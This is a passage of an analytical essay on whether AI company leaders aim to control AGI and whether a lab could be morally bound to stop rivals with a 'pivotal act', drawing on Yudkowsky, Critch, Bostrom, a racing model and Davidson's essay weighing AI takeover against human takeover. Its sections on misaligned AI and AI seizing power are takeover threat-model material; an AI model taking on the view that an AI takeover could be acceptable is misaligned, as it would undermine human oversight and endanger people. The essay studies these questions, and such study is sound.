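Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal and quoted from it in a court filing. OpenAI responded in January 2026 by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out*. The journal is better evidence of Brockman's motives than his emails, because he wasn't writing it to impress anyone.

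Brockman wrote of Musk in November 2017, "The true answer is that we want him out." He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that turning it into a for-profit company without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers used these passages to argue that the other founders had hidden their plans. OpenAI replied that Musk's staff knew the other founders preferred a for-profit company, and that the founders had never told Musk they accepted his terms. Brockman was judging his own conduct in moral terms when he thought nobody else would read it, which makes it hard to believe that he used moral language only to persuade others. But he was worrying about being fair to a colleague, not about who should control AGI.

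OpenAI also published notes of a call from September 2017, in which Musk said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. According to OpenAI, Musk said in the same negotiations that he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI also says he surprised the other founders, when they discussed who would succeed him, by talking about his children controlling AGI. If this is accurate, Musk was treating control of AGI as something a family could inherit. But OpenAI was defending itself against him in court, and it quoted no notes from the time that record the remark about his children.

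Another document from the case, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, is an October 2022 email in which Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a language model people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before a competitor did, to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In 2015 he had described putting AI in many hands as the safest future, but here he also wanted to give it away to keep competitors out. He may have thought that fewer developers would mean less danger, but the passage shows more clearly that he wanted OpenAI to stay ahead.

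### Altman and the ring of power

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, but nobody was hurt. In a blog post responding to the attack, Altman tried to explain why there had been so much "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. He wrote that "once you see AGI you can't unsee it", and that this had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things".

The ring in *The Lord of the Rings* gives its wearer power to dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who handles it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* explains that Altman was using the ring to describe the struggle over who would control AGI, not AGI itself. The comparison suits moral conviction particularly well because the wizard Gandalf refuses the ring for fear that he would be tempted to use it to do good.

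Altman wants to share AI, whereas Tolkien's heroes destroy the ring. Later that month, in *Our principles* (2026), he wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power "in a decentralized way", and that he thought the second outcome much better. He promised to resist the concentration of power and said that democratic processes, "not just" AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI. In August he told a podcaster that "people" should "deeply control the future", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reports.

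Altman has argued publicly against using AI to rule others and against letting a few companies control it, while continuing to build it. OpenAI had already called for people around the world to decide democratically what AI systems may do, but admitted that it did not know how to design a process for this. Until someone does, the companies will continue to decide much of what AI systems may do.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to people. These limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. They also argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That is true of market power, but competition can also make every company less careful.

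### Amodei's case for democracies

Dario Amodei, who once worked at OpenAI and now heads its rival Anthropic, argues for being first in AI mainly on behalf of countries rather than companies. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own.

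Later in the essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should get a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, even its worst adversaries might find it better to stop competing. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

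Amodei's plan comes closer to ruling others than anything in the OpenAI emails. It is much milder than Russell's ultimatum, because Amodei did not propose to govern the coalition's adversaries or to attack any that refused the offer. But those countries would have to choose between accepting the coalition's terms and facing an army they could not match. Democratic leaders answer to their own voters, not to the people of China or Russia.

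In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay about the dangers of AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party using AI to seize power, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies as threats. He admitted that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to say this. AI companies have enormous data centres, the best models and the most expertise, and some are in daily contact with many millions of people whom they could try to manipulate. They mainly lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state. Amodei wanted the public to watch how these companies govern themselves. Someone secretly planning to take control would have little reason to draw attention to the possibility, except perhaps to seem trustworthy.

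Amodei is also impatient with governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Two hobbits try to get Treebeard to defend his forest before an army cuts it down, whereas Henrik might have concluded that somebody faster should take charge of the forest.

Amodei returned to the question of who should build AI first in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top" and denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow. When researchers join the company because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more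 interested in the practice.

This adds a term to the earlier formula. If a careful company also makes its rivals safer by some amount r, joining the race is worthwhile when p × a + r > d. Amodei acknowledged that a leading company can do more to make its rivals safer but also speeds up the whole field, so being ahead increases both r and d. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. This view is difficult to check because nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other companies would have worked if Anthropic had never existed.

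Amodei rejected this argument for companies but accepted it for countries. He considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage in which he called it very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

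*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. It argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If China is determined to race regardless, it would want development to resume as slowly as possible "without losing to China". Even these critics therefore accept the argument for being first as a last resort, but they disagree with Amodei about how much to try before relying on it.

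### Sincere or self-serving?

Many critics think AI leaders use moral language because it benefits them. *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging* lists claims that OpenAI was making at the same time and the audience each one suited. The prospect of owning world-changing AI attracted talented researchers, concern about safety reassured the public and regulators, and investors heard that safety would not cost much. These claims could be useful and still be true, but it is hard to believe all of them at once.

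Altman gets most of this criticism. A few days before the attack on his home, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described many of his statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought. After his post about the ring, The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* pointed out that he had raised billions of dollars largely through his rhetoric. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* condemned the violence but found his appeal for calm unconvincing, because he had praised the democratic process while OpenAI was lobbying in Illinois. Platformer saw that lobbying as "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability".

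Altman's call for limits in November was also criticized. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought that limits that keep moving amount to no limits. Downes's criticism is a little unfair, since a rule that forces a company to prove its safeguards work could stop it for years, though that depends on who judges the proof.

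Others believe the leaders mean what they say. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects the common charge that Amodei spreads fear to protect his market position, and sees in him "a genuine obligation" to describe what he thinks is coming. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who in 2015 knew people worried about AI thinks the emails confirm that OpenAI's founders really meant to create a charity, since hardly anyone then expected AI to make money. But another commenter there suspects Altman planned from the start to turn charitable donations into a fortune.

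As with the conquerors, the most useful evidence comes from choices in which conviction and interest conflict. Anthropic's delay is one such choice, because it gives competitors time to catch up. Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, adds that the company is moving many researchers from making its models more capable to making them safer. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than any essay, but they are not conclusive, because tighter security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property and a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains instead that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job but does not argue for it, a mistake that a sincere leader can make as easily as a cynical one.

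Ambition and conviction can also be hard to separate within one person. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer told Altman that he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" in OpenAI's early history, putting himself in a position to build a transformative technology. Altman answered by talking about his belief in AGI. Both men could be right, since an ambitious person who believes AGI will matter more than anything else has a good reason to want to be the one who builds it.

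### Is anyone planning to take control?

| Document | Who should build AI first? | Who should control it? | Does it support ruling others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's emails, May and June 2015 | Someone other than Google | A foundation run by five people | No |
| Musk's board plan, September 2017 | OpenAI | Musk at first, then a larger board | No |
| "Honest Thoughts", September 2017 | OpenAI | No single person | No, it opposes dictatorship |
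| Altman's principles, April 2026 | Not addressed | People in general, through democratic processes | No |
| "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024 | A coalition of democracies | The same coalition | Partly, by pressing adversaries to stop competing |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", 2026 | Not authoritarian states | Companies, within limits set by law | No |

None of these documents shows the head of an AI company planning to gain power over the public by force, threats or deception. In his lawsuit, Musk accuses OpenAI's founders of deceiving him, but the dispute is about a single organisation. Musk's own demand was also for control of a company, and he made it openly to people who were free to refuse and did.

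The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Most of the private emails date from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI was a small laboratory whose main achievements included a program that played a video game. Both sides in the lawsuit chose which passages to publicise. For later years we depend much more on the leaders' public statements, and a leader who planned to seize control would not say so publicly.

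A leader who has no such plan today might also form one later. Sutskever and Brockman accepted that Musk did not intend at the time to keep absolute control, but they expected him to change his mind when AGI was close. They warned him that by then the company would matter more than any individual who threatened to leave it.

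## Could preventing an AI catastrophe make taking control a duty?

A leader who has never wanted power could still come to see taking it as a duty if a rival's AI might cause a catastrophe. Suppose Ines runs the first laboratory to build an AI far more capable than people, and her AI reliably does what she intends. Five other laboratories are a year behind. Suppose also that if any of them builds an equally capable AI that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, that AI will kill everyone.

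Suppose each of the five projects has a 20% chance of making that mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them makes it is about 67%. If Ines persuaded three of them to stop, the chance would still be 36%. But her own AI could disable all five overnight without hurting anybody.

Ines's case is stronger than Russell's, because he was prepared to risk a war and she expects no deaths from taking control. The rival researchers would die in the catastrophe too, so she would be saving the people she overruled. She also cannot wait for conclusive proof, because the proof might be the catastrophe. If she holds back out of respect for the property of five companies, billions of people may die.

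Her decision is easy because the example assumes that her AI is safe, that it can stop the others harmlessly and that nothing milder would work. A real leader would have to establish all three.

### One act or lasting rule?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a well-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world with AI, five others could too. In his view, if the most powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the disaster unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. Building a weak, safe AI would not help either, because someone else would build a stronger one.

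Yudkowsky concluded that the first developers must use their AI for a "pivotal act", one action that permanently removes the danger of an AI catastrophe. His usual example is destroying the world's advanced AI chips. He says he does not recommend this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks any AI that could do something so drastic could also kill everyone if it went wrong, so no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act.

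Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that could perform a pivotal act if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Few moral rules would permit that risk, but he thought the alternative was almost certain death for everybody.

Yudkowsky thought nobody was on course to build an AI that met even this low standard, so the argument does not justify action by any existing laboratory. A leader who cites him to justify taking control must therefore claim to have solved a problem that Yudkowsky considered unsolved.

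In principle, a pivotal act falls far short of ruling. Ines could disable the five projects without making laws or collecting taxes. But people would still know how to make chips and train AI, and the laboratories she had attacked would have reason to start again in secret. To remove the danger permanently, she would probably have to keep watching them and keep the power to strike, which is how Henrik ended up with inspectors in every country.

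Even if Ines never used her AI again, she would own the only one, and nobody could stop her if she changed her mind. If having that power over people is enough to dominate them, she would dominate everyone from the first night.

Some possible pivotal acts involve no force. For example, an AI might run simulated researchers at enormous speed so that they could work out how to make AI safe while rivals were still building their own systems. This would leave the rivals free, but it would protect the world only if they used the researchers' findings.

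### The next dangerous invention

AI may not be the last technology that could destroy civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

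Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would be able and willing to do it. Another dangerous technology could be a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, which frightened states might use even though none of them wanted a war. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create this problem.

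Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

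Bostrom doubts that people could stop inventing things or that enough of them could become kind. He sees two general remedies, extremely effective policing and global government. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an attack. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of the world's income.

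He admits that such a system could help despots survive rebellions and help an intolerant majority suppress unpopular ways of life. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become bland and guarded. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, that government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system left switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on.

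Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can operate the system, and showing officials only what they need to know. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic. This is possible, but people often make the same argument for powers they want. Bostrom also acknowledges that he has not shown how likely the safeguards are to work.

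Bostrom's hypothesis does not by itself require the world government to be legitimate. It also allows for a single superpower dominant enough to impose a protective scheme on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom does not say that this would be desirable overall, but his reasoning shows how easily concern for safety can lead to accepting a conqueror, since a conqueror might prevent catastrophes as well as an elected government could.

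The hypothesis also undermines the idea that Ines could act once and then stop. Like Henrik after the plague, she would seem to have a duty to keep her power, so that she is ready for the next black ball.

However, the longer a government holds power, the more opportunities there are for that power to fall into the wrong hands. Suppose, as an invented example, that a world government has only a 1% chance per decade of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove. The chance is almost 10% over a century and about 40% over five centuries. Any lasting protection against catastrophes also needs lasting safeguards against whoever provides it.

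### Planning to use force

Ines's plan to build an AI that could stop her rivals could do harm long before she has one. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch writes that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted a laboratory with advanced AI to shut down all the others by force. When he questioned them, they typically replied that "it's the only morally right thing for them to do". He was relieved that the successful AI companies did not seem to agree.

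Critch expects that a laboratory with such a plan would have to hire people who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and that other institutions would not want to work with them. As the staff grew, they would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they succeeded, they would feel pressure to use their AI quickly, before anyone could stop them, and might do something rash that made a catastrophe more likely.

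Rivals would also learn of the plan as employees changed jobs. They would have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and might race harder and take more risks. If they did, the laboratory's plan would have increased the recklessness it was meant to stop.

Ines might try to avoid these effects by keeping her plan secret, but she would then have to deceive her staff and the public, and a leak would frighten people even more. Even a laboratory with no such plan may be unable to convince anyone of that because, as Patell and Guest argued about states, an aggressive leader can imitate a restrained one. The mere possibility of a pivotal act could therefore cause the harm Critch describes, though a laboratory that openly supported one would surely make it worse.

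Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act is invalid. He accepts that unsafe AI could cause human extinction and that someone will probably build it if the world lets other projects continue. He says "the world" where supporters of a pivotal act say "the group", because he does not think the first laboratory has to stop the others itself. He expects the laboratory to develop surprising abilities on the way to building advanced AI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help regulate everyone, including the laboratory.

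He even supports developing ways to disable dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to do it. A town can reasonably want someone to be able to cut off a factory's electricity without wanting a competing factory to have that power.

One reader of Critch's essay replied that people who support pivotal acts are much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments, not making a logical mistake, and that telling them "humanity" should deal with the problem does not give them a plan. This is a fair reply to the charge of fallacy, because Critch's conclusion no longer follows if regulation is hopeless. But supporters must then defend their pessimism, which is a political forecast, and skill at building AI is little evidence of skill at political forecasting.

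Another reader asked why Ines would have to stop the other laboratories. Her AI could instead make people harder to kill, for example by developing vaccines quickly. It could also help countries reach agreements, or shut down another AI only after it had tried to harm people. The reader later conceded that attackers often have the advantage over defenders and that a cautious project might fall behind careless ones. Waiting for an attack would be a mistake if a misaligned AI could kill everyone in a day, but if it needed months to prepare, Ines would have time to catch it without attacking anyone innocent.

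Critch went further in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He accepted that the world might have to change course to be safe, but suggested that many people and institutions could change its course through many separate acts. Coordinating them would be harder than having one laboratory do everything, but would probably mean taking less extreme risks.

### What hostility does to a race

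A mathematical model also gives some support to Critch's fear that hostility leads to recklessness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

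A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 0.5 and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/0.5, or two percentage points. When it wins instead of its rival, it gains e as long as the AI is safe, so the expected gain is 0.02 × s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

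The teams will keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when s = 0.25/e. For n teams the general formula is

s = μ/(en)

with s never rising above 1. If both teams have an enmity of 1, they choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If their enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 50%. At 0.25 or less, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

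The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and μ = 0.5, these give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Less enmity between the teams makes the race safer in every case compared. More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know least about where they and their rivals stand. A weak team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry.

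Armstrong and colleagues discuss enmity without saying where it comes from. Ordinary rivalry or greed could cause it, but so could moral condemnation. If a team thinks its rival would use a safe AI to enslave the world, it will value the rival's success at close to 0. Musk's belief that DeepMind wanted "one mind to rule the world" would have had this effect whether or not he was right.

A duty to perform a pivotal act would increase the danger. If each team expects the winner to shut the others down by force, each has more to lose from a rival's success. Each also has less reason to care whether a rival's AI is safe, since a safe AI would follow its owner's order to shut the other teams down. Two teams could therefore endanger everyone by sincerely trying to protect the world from each other.

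The race can still be dangerous when every team prefers a rival's victory to a disaster. When Brockman proposed the slogan "better red than dead", he was in effect asking OpenAI to keep its enmity below 1. But at an enmity of 0.5, when teams think a rival's success is half as good as their own, the chance of disaster in this example is still at least 50%.

These percentages are not forecasts. With μ set at 0.5, a team can gain twice as much advantage from taking no precautions as from the largest possible difference in capability. If μ were 2, two teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would take every precaution, even at an enmity of 1. The model also leaves out agreements between the teams, though the paper suggests that building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects would reduce the danger.

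### Rules that an enemy could accept

If hostility makes a race dangerous, a team could make it safer by giving its rivals less reason to fear its success. Yudkowsky considered how to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a powerful AI should do if it could be made safe. He wrote that the AI's programmers would be "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger say than anyone else, and told them not to hijack the destiny of humankind.

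He asked readers to imagine that members of al-Qaeda are building the first powerful AI. They hold all of al-Qaeda's beliefs, but they are careful, skilled and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. One of them asks, as a thought experiment, what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building such an AI.

Another programmer suggests telling him to study the Quran and do what it says, but the others see that he would never accept this. He might be persuaded only by advice that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky reverses the question and asks what he would tell the terrorists, then follows that advice himself. He would not want them to build their creed into the AI, so he should not build in his own.

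He concluded that the AI should look for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act where people's wishes converged. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to push humanity towards a particular future, and it would shut down safely if it could not work out what people wanted.

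Two rivals who sincerely adopted this rule would have much less reason to fear each other. In the racing model, each would value the other's safe success almost as highly as its own. Yudkowsky wanted this effect, since one of his aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the first AI's design.

Ines can also use the thought experiment to test her plan. She could imagine a laboratory whose beliefs she finds appalling, equally sure that its own AI is safe and hers is not, and ask whether she would want it to disable her project. Adding the condition that only a laboratory that is right should act would not protect her, because the other laboratory also thinks it is right and would still attack.

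The rule does not remove every reason for conflict. The terrorists accept it partly because they expect that wiser people would all become Muslims. Yudkowsky presumably expects something different, so at least one of them must be wrong. He considered letting a trusted person look at the outcome before the AI acted, but did not want the terrorists to interfere if they learned that everyone would become an atheist. Their agreement would therefore depend partly on not knowing the outcome.

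It is also an agreement among people already willing to treat others as equals. Yudkowsky left out anyone who simply wanted to own the world and anyone who lacked the moral caution to doubt himself. The argument can therefore persuade a fanatic not to impose his creed only if he is decent rather than selfish.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody would have asked the people whose wishes the AI was working out. The Bolsheviks also claimed to know what workers would want once they understood their situation. Yudkowsky recognised this danger with human leaders, writing that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out a man's true wishes when that man has heard the argument and still disagrees. He thought an AI might be different because it could understand people far better than a politician and would not share the human tendency to meddle in other people's lives for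 their own good. He may be right, but the people affected would have to take the programmers' word for it.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restricts the proposal to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. The proposal is therefore of little use to a laboratory that can barely keep its AI safe. Such a laboratory would have to choose a much simpler task, such as stopping its rivals, and still have to decide what to do with its power afterwards.

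### Would human rule be better than AI rule?

The argument for a pivotal act assumes that almost anything would be better than losing control to AI. Tom Davidson questions this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He leans towards thinking that an AI that took over the world would do less harm than a human who did.

Davidson points out that developers deliberately train AI systems to be kind, honest and patient, whereas evolution often favored selfishness or cruelty in humans. He considers an AI less likely than a human to be sadistic or vengeful. He also thinks an AI that managed to seize power would be extremely competent, and so less likely than a human ruler to make a disastrous mistake.

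But Davidson is comparing the humans and AIs that would actually take over, and they are probably worse than average. An AI takeover would suggest that its developers' safety training had failed. A human who seized control would probably be self-obsessed and callous. Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. Future developers may train AI much more for productivity than for kindness, and a human who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat people.

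In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that an AI takeover would be much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction. AI systems often learn goals that their trainers did not intend, and many such goals might be incompatible with human survival. Almost no human wants everyone dead, and things could still improve later even under a terrible human ruler.

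Another reader answered that we cannot infer from history what someone with unlimited power would do. Hitler needed followers, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace people with machines he preferred. The first reader thought dictators mostly want something from other people, even if only their fear, and so would want to keep some of them alive.

The objection about extinction is strong, and Davidson's essay does not settle it. But his comparison weakens the case for taking control, because it treats human rule as a possible catastrophe in its own right. In Henrik's calculation, a good future was worth 1, bad rule 0.2 and the plague 0. If bad rule were instead worth −1, as far below the plague as a good future is above it, then at even odds of a plague he would need to be 75% sure that he would rule well, up from 37.5%.

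Davidson says that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on how strongly they want to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's freedom. If he is right, Ines's wish to prevent a disaster does not make her safe. She might be much kinder than the callous dictator he describes and still care too little about these things to stop herself from taking control.

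### Agreement and delay

If there is another way to stop the five laboratories, Ines loses her best argument for stopping them herself. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 offer one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from Yudkowsky's institute, recommended building the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI and then coordinating an international halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also called on governments to impose an international ban. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged in *AGI Ruin* that stopping progress everywhere would remove the deadline.

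The AI Futures Project wanted a pause, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Brockman proposed limits. These measures would cause different amounts of delay, but all of them could reduce the danger without putting one laboratory in charge.

Even an imperfect agreement could weaken Ines's argument. If it stopped four of the five laboratories, the chance of disaster in the example would fall from 67% to 20%. If it also made the last one safer, halving its chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of disaster would fall to 10%. That is still a dreadful risk, but Ines would have to compare it with the risks of her own plan, including the chance that her AI is less safe than she thinks.

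Bostrom gives good reasons to worry about relying on agreements. They can take decades to negotiate. All sides in the Cold War accepted the danger of nuclear war, but after decades of only limited disarmament, the threat remains. A new technology might leave no time for talks between the first clear warning and the catastrophe. But these are mainly reasons to start negotiating early. Slower development would give governments more time to negotiate and more chances to see the demonstrations that Critch hoped would persuade them.

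An international ban might also require force. Yudkowsky and Soares would have governments destroy a forbidden data centre if nothing else worked. A country that had never signed the treaty could fairly object that others were imposing their will on it, much as the Soviets could have objected to Russell's ultimatum. Unlike a pivotal act, though, the ban would also bind the governments enforcing it. They would give up the technology they denied to others, while Ines would keep hers. They would also have published their rules in advance, and each could refuse to support an attack it thought unjustified.

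An agreement could still fail. Ines might then learn that one of the five laboratories was days from switching on an AI that would probably kill everyone, and that no government would act in time. If she was right and did nothing, everyone would probably die. The danger would give her a reason to stop that laboratory, but not to disable the other four or remain in charge afterwards. She would also have to answer for how she became the only person who could act. If she had spent the previous years racing ahead of her rivals and telling governments that a treaty was hopeless, she would have helped create the emergency.

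## How far can a leader trust the judgement that they must take control?

Henrik's calculation depended on how likely he was to rule well, which he estimated himself. Ines also has to judge that her own AI is safe and that her rivals' AI is not. Both are sincere, but leaders who would rule badly may feel just as sure of themselves as those who would rule well. If so, a leader's confidence is poor evidence of how a takeover would turn out.

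### Sincere revolutionaries

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), written fourteen years before he called for a pivotal act, Yudkowsky suggested that humans may have evolved to rebel in the sincere belief that they are morally better than the people in power, and then to abuse power themselves. For much of human history, a man who gained power could use it to leave more descendants. He would have won few followers by announcing that plan, and most people can't lie perfectly. He would have been more persuasive if he honestly believed that the group needed him to replace its corrupt leaders. Once in charge, he might find, without having planned it, that he enjoyed power and felt he deserved some reward for his trouble. The leaders he overthrew might have started out just as honestly.

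A leader's approval of a takeover is weaker evidence that it would help people if he is biased towards taking control. Suppose that one takeover in ten would help. An unbiased leader approves of 90% of the helpful ones and 10% of the harmful ones, so a takeover he approves of has a 50% chance of helping. A biased leader also approves of 90% of the helpful ones, but he approves of 80% of the harmful ones too. His approval raises the chance that a takeover will help from 10% to only about 11%, though he may feel as certain as the unbiased leader.

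Yudkowsky's rule for people biased towards believing that their taking power would help the tribe is "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He deliberately made the wording paradoxical because, if the rule applied only when seizing power *seemed* to help the tribe, a biased person would answer that in his case it really would.

One reader asked what happens to the rule when the stakes become enormous. Another answered that it becomes even more important not to rely on a feeling that a plan will work. Henrik could correctly reply that wrongly doing nothing would also do more harm. But his decision would still depend on trusting his own judgement, which Yudkowsky's argument gives him reason to doubt.

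Yudkowsky is a consequentialist, meaning he judges acts by their results, so he does not think seizing power is wrong in itself. He thinks people get better results if they allow for their own bias. He imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, so they would need a rule to be more selfish.

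Marta would refuse to rule people without their agreement even if a perfect test proved she would do it well. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a leader who passed such a test would lose the main reason to hold back, so an ambitious leader has a motive to believe he would pass.

The evolutionary story is hard to test, but there are other explanations for why power corrupts. Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on the mathematical model of AI races, doubted in the comments that power changes people much. He wrote that a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, but a politician who does the same is corrupt. If Armstrong is right, a leader could examine his motives, find no craving for power, and still become corrupt by behaving as he always had.

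### Would an AI judge better?

Yudkowsky did not extend his rule to a well-designed AI, because he thought the tendency to abuse power was a specific biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in such an AI's code. If the AI concluded, after considering every side effect, that it should sacrifice one person to save five, he would not take this as a sign that something had gone wrong with it.

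Phil Goetz, another commenter, asked whether corruption comes from human evolution or from competition in general. If ruthlessness gives an advantage, competing AIs might work that out without inheriting a taste for power. Goetz suspected that Yudkowsky's claim held only for a single AI in complete control of the world. Someone else pointed out that corruptible humans would be writing the program. Today's AI systems also learn from human writing, which includes many of the excuses people have given for seizing power.

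The exemption does not help Ines much. She could ask her AI whether to take control, but she would first have to judge that it was well designed, and she has strong reasons to want to believe that.

Another objection was that Yudkowsky blamed human bias for a problem that comes partly from the world being hard to predict. Jef Allbright argued that the end does justify the means, but only as far as someone can specify the end. He said that consequences multiply and nobody has all the relevant facts, so no way of reasoning can get far by betting on specific long-term results, and any intelligent being has to fall back on rules of thumb. Goetz agreed, and distrusted any argument that relied on a perfect reasoner. The commenter Cyan replied that unpredictability was beside the point, because evolved biases would lead people astray even if they considered only acts with predictable effects.

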